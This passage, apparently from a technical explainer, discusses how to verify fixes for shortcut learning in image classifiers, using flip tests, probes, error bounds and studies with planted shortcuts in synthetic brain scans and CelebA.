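| Watermark | 86.2% | Not given here | 85.8% |
| Both | Not given here | Not given here | 98.2% |

Varying only one feature made the network worse when the other was misleading, although worst-group accuracy rose each time.

A flip test can also miss shortcuts when a model uses several at once. Alavi trained networks on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the answer because the other seven outweighed it, and in three of five runs the flip test found none of them. All eight were detectable from the change in score. A low flip rate is therefore good evidence of a repair only if the scores barely change either.

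Counterfactual edits can also give an upper limit on a model's error. If an edit keeps the right answer the same, the model can be wrong on the edited image only if it was wrong on the original or changed its answer. If e₀ is the error on the original images, F the flip rate and δ the share of faulty edits, then apart from sampling error,

error on correctly edited images ≤ e₀ + F / (1 − δ)

With an error of 10%, a flip rate of 3% and 6% faulty edits, the limit is about 13.2%. In Alavi's tests on birds, the limits were 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured errors were 1.6% to 1.8%. The limit applies only to the kinds of edit tested, so it doesn't cover shortcuts nobody has thought of. After a repair, the developer should repeat the counterfactual test for every plausible shortcut, as Sarkar did when he found that sensitivity to other factors had risen.

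### What a probe can and can't show

A probe may still find the suspected feature after a successful repair, because a network doesn't necessarily use everything it encodes. But the network could start relying on that feature again if it is trained further.

*BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) studied this with networks that recognise blond hair in CelebA. It compared standard training, group DRO, and group DRO with a penalty that brings the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour closer together. It also froze each feature extractor and trained a new final layer on the original biased data. The figures are averages over three runs.

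| Measure | Standard training | Group DRO | Group DRO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 43.9% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy with a new final layer | 40.0% | 40.7% | 64.1% |
| Probe's accuracy at predicting sex | 93.2% | 92.5% | 72.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy after 30 more epochs of standard training | 40.9% | 42.6% | 44.4% |

Group DRO doubled worst-group accuracy but left the probe's results almost unchanged. Counterfactual pairs would be a better test of whether the original network still uses sex to recognise blond hair.

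The test with a new final layer shows what may happen if another developer reuses the feature extractor. The penalty helped in that case, but nearly all of its benefit disappeared when standard training of the whole network resumed. A hospital that plans to keep training the model on its own X-rays should check them for the original correlation and repeat the verification after each update.

Deng and colleagues also explain why a small distance between the groups' average representations can't certify a repair. For C classes and a representation with d numbers, they measure

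(1/C) Σ ‖μ(y, men) − μ(y, women)‖² / d

where μ is a group's average representation and the sum runs over the classes y. The penalty reduced this distance from 0.074 to almost zero, but the probe could still predict sex with 72% accuracy. Two groups can have the same average and still differ. For example, one number in the representation might be −1 or 1 for men, equally often, and always 0 for women.

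The distance also depends on the scale of the representation. Halving every number in it and doubling the final layer's weights would leave every answer unchanged but reduce the measured distance by three-quarters. A developer could therefore report a much smaller distance without repairing anything.

Trying to remove all information about an attribute can also remove useful information. With the penalty, a probe's accuracy at detecting lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%. In a medical model, the lost information could be a real sign of disease, so passing shouldn't require a perfect score on a probe.

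### Testing a repair on a known cause

With natural images, nobody can be sure what the complete cause was. Researchers can instead introduce a known cause, repair the network, and compare the network with one that never had the fault. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) did this with 2,002 synthetic brain scans in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*.

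The researchers simulated a disease by changing the shape of one brain region. In some scans, they also changed a second region that the disease did not affect. This planted change appeared in 70% of diseased scans and 30% of healthy ones, so a network could use it as a shortcut. They then simulated the same patients without it. The table shows the results when the two regions were next to each other, averaged over five training runs. Each pair gives the rate for patients in the group with the planted change, then the rate for the others. The first row keeps the same groups, but no patient has the planted change.

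| Training | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted change | 85.4% / 86.5% | 15.3% / 16.4% | 84.8% |
| Planted change, standard training | 93.9% / 73.5% | 26.8% / 7.8% | 87.7% |
| Planted change, reweighting | 84.3% / 84.7% | 14.4% / 16.3% | 84.3% |
| Planted change, unlearning | 92.7% / 81.5% | 26.8% / 12.4% | 86.7% |

Reweighting brought all the rates close to those of the network trained without the shortcut. Sensitivity fell by almost 10 points for patients with the planted change, much as it did for patients with a device in the earlier example. Without the comparison network, this drop could look like levelling down. Overall accuracy also fell, because the shortcut had helped on test scans with the same correlation as the training data.

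*Unlearning* trains the network to recognise the disease while making it unable to predict who has the planted change. Its predictions of the planted change fell to chance, but an 11-point gap in sensitivity remained, so a network can be unable to predict a feature and still be affected by it. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the signs of the disease and the planted change may have been too similar to separate.

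The comparison scans, which lacked the planted change, also revealed harm that a test on faulty data alone would have missed. When Stanley and colleagues applied unlearning to these scans, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 79.3%. Training a separate network for each group created a 23-point gap in sensitivity between the groups, because they had different shares of diseased patients. On real data, an investigator might have blamed that gap on the original shortcut.

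A method that works on planted faults may not work on natural ones. The synthetic scans used by Stanley and colleagues had one localised shortcut, and reweighting used perfect labels for it. Natural images can have several related shortcuts and inaccurate labels. The researchers also tested only one network design and caution that their results are unlikely to apply directly to real data.

*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) tests penalties designed to make a model rely less on a shortcut, using synthetic data where the correct weights are known. The penalties failed when the shortcut was correlated with useful features that nobody had labelled. One penalty, which favours using few features, put all the weight on the shortcut because the shortcut could replace two useful features.

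A more realistic check is to plant a shortcut in the actual medical images and ask a separate team to find and repair it without knowing what it is. The natural shortcuts would still complicate the search. The planted shortcut should be about as strong as the suspected natural cause, because an obvious mark on the image would make the task too easy.

Evidence from studies of natural failures is usually less conclusive. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest X-rays and brain scans that they had randomly rotated, stretched, resized and distorted, hoping to make it harder for the networks to use a patient's race, age or sex as a shortcut. On chest X-rays, differences in error rate shrank by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, so most of each difference remained.

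On brain scans, the differences between age groups shrank by 53% and those between the sexes by 31%, but the test set had only 243 scans, probably from about 55 patients. Wang and colleagues used a single random seed for all their analyses.

The networks encoded less demographic information after this training, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that this information influenced their answers less. They may be right, but random distortions can also improve a network for reasons unrelated to demographic shortcuts. A control network could be trained with equally strong distortions that leave the demographic information intact. If the differences between groups shrank just as much, removing that information would be an unlikely explanation for the improvement.
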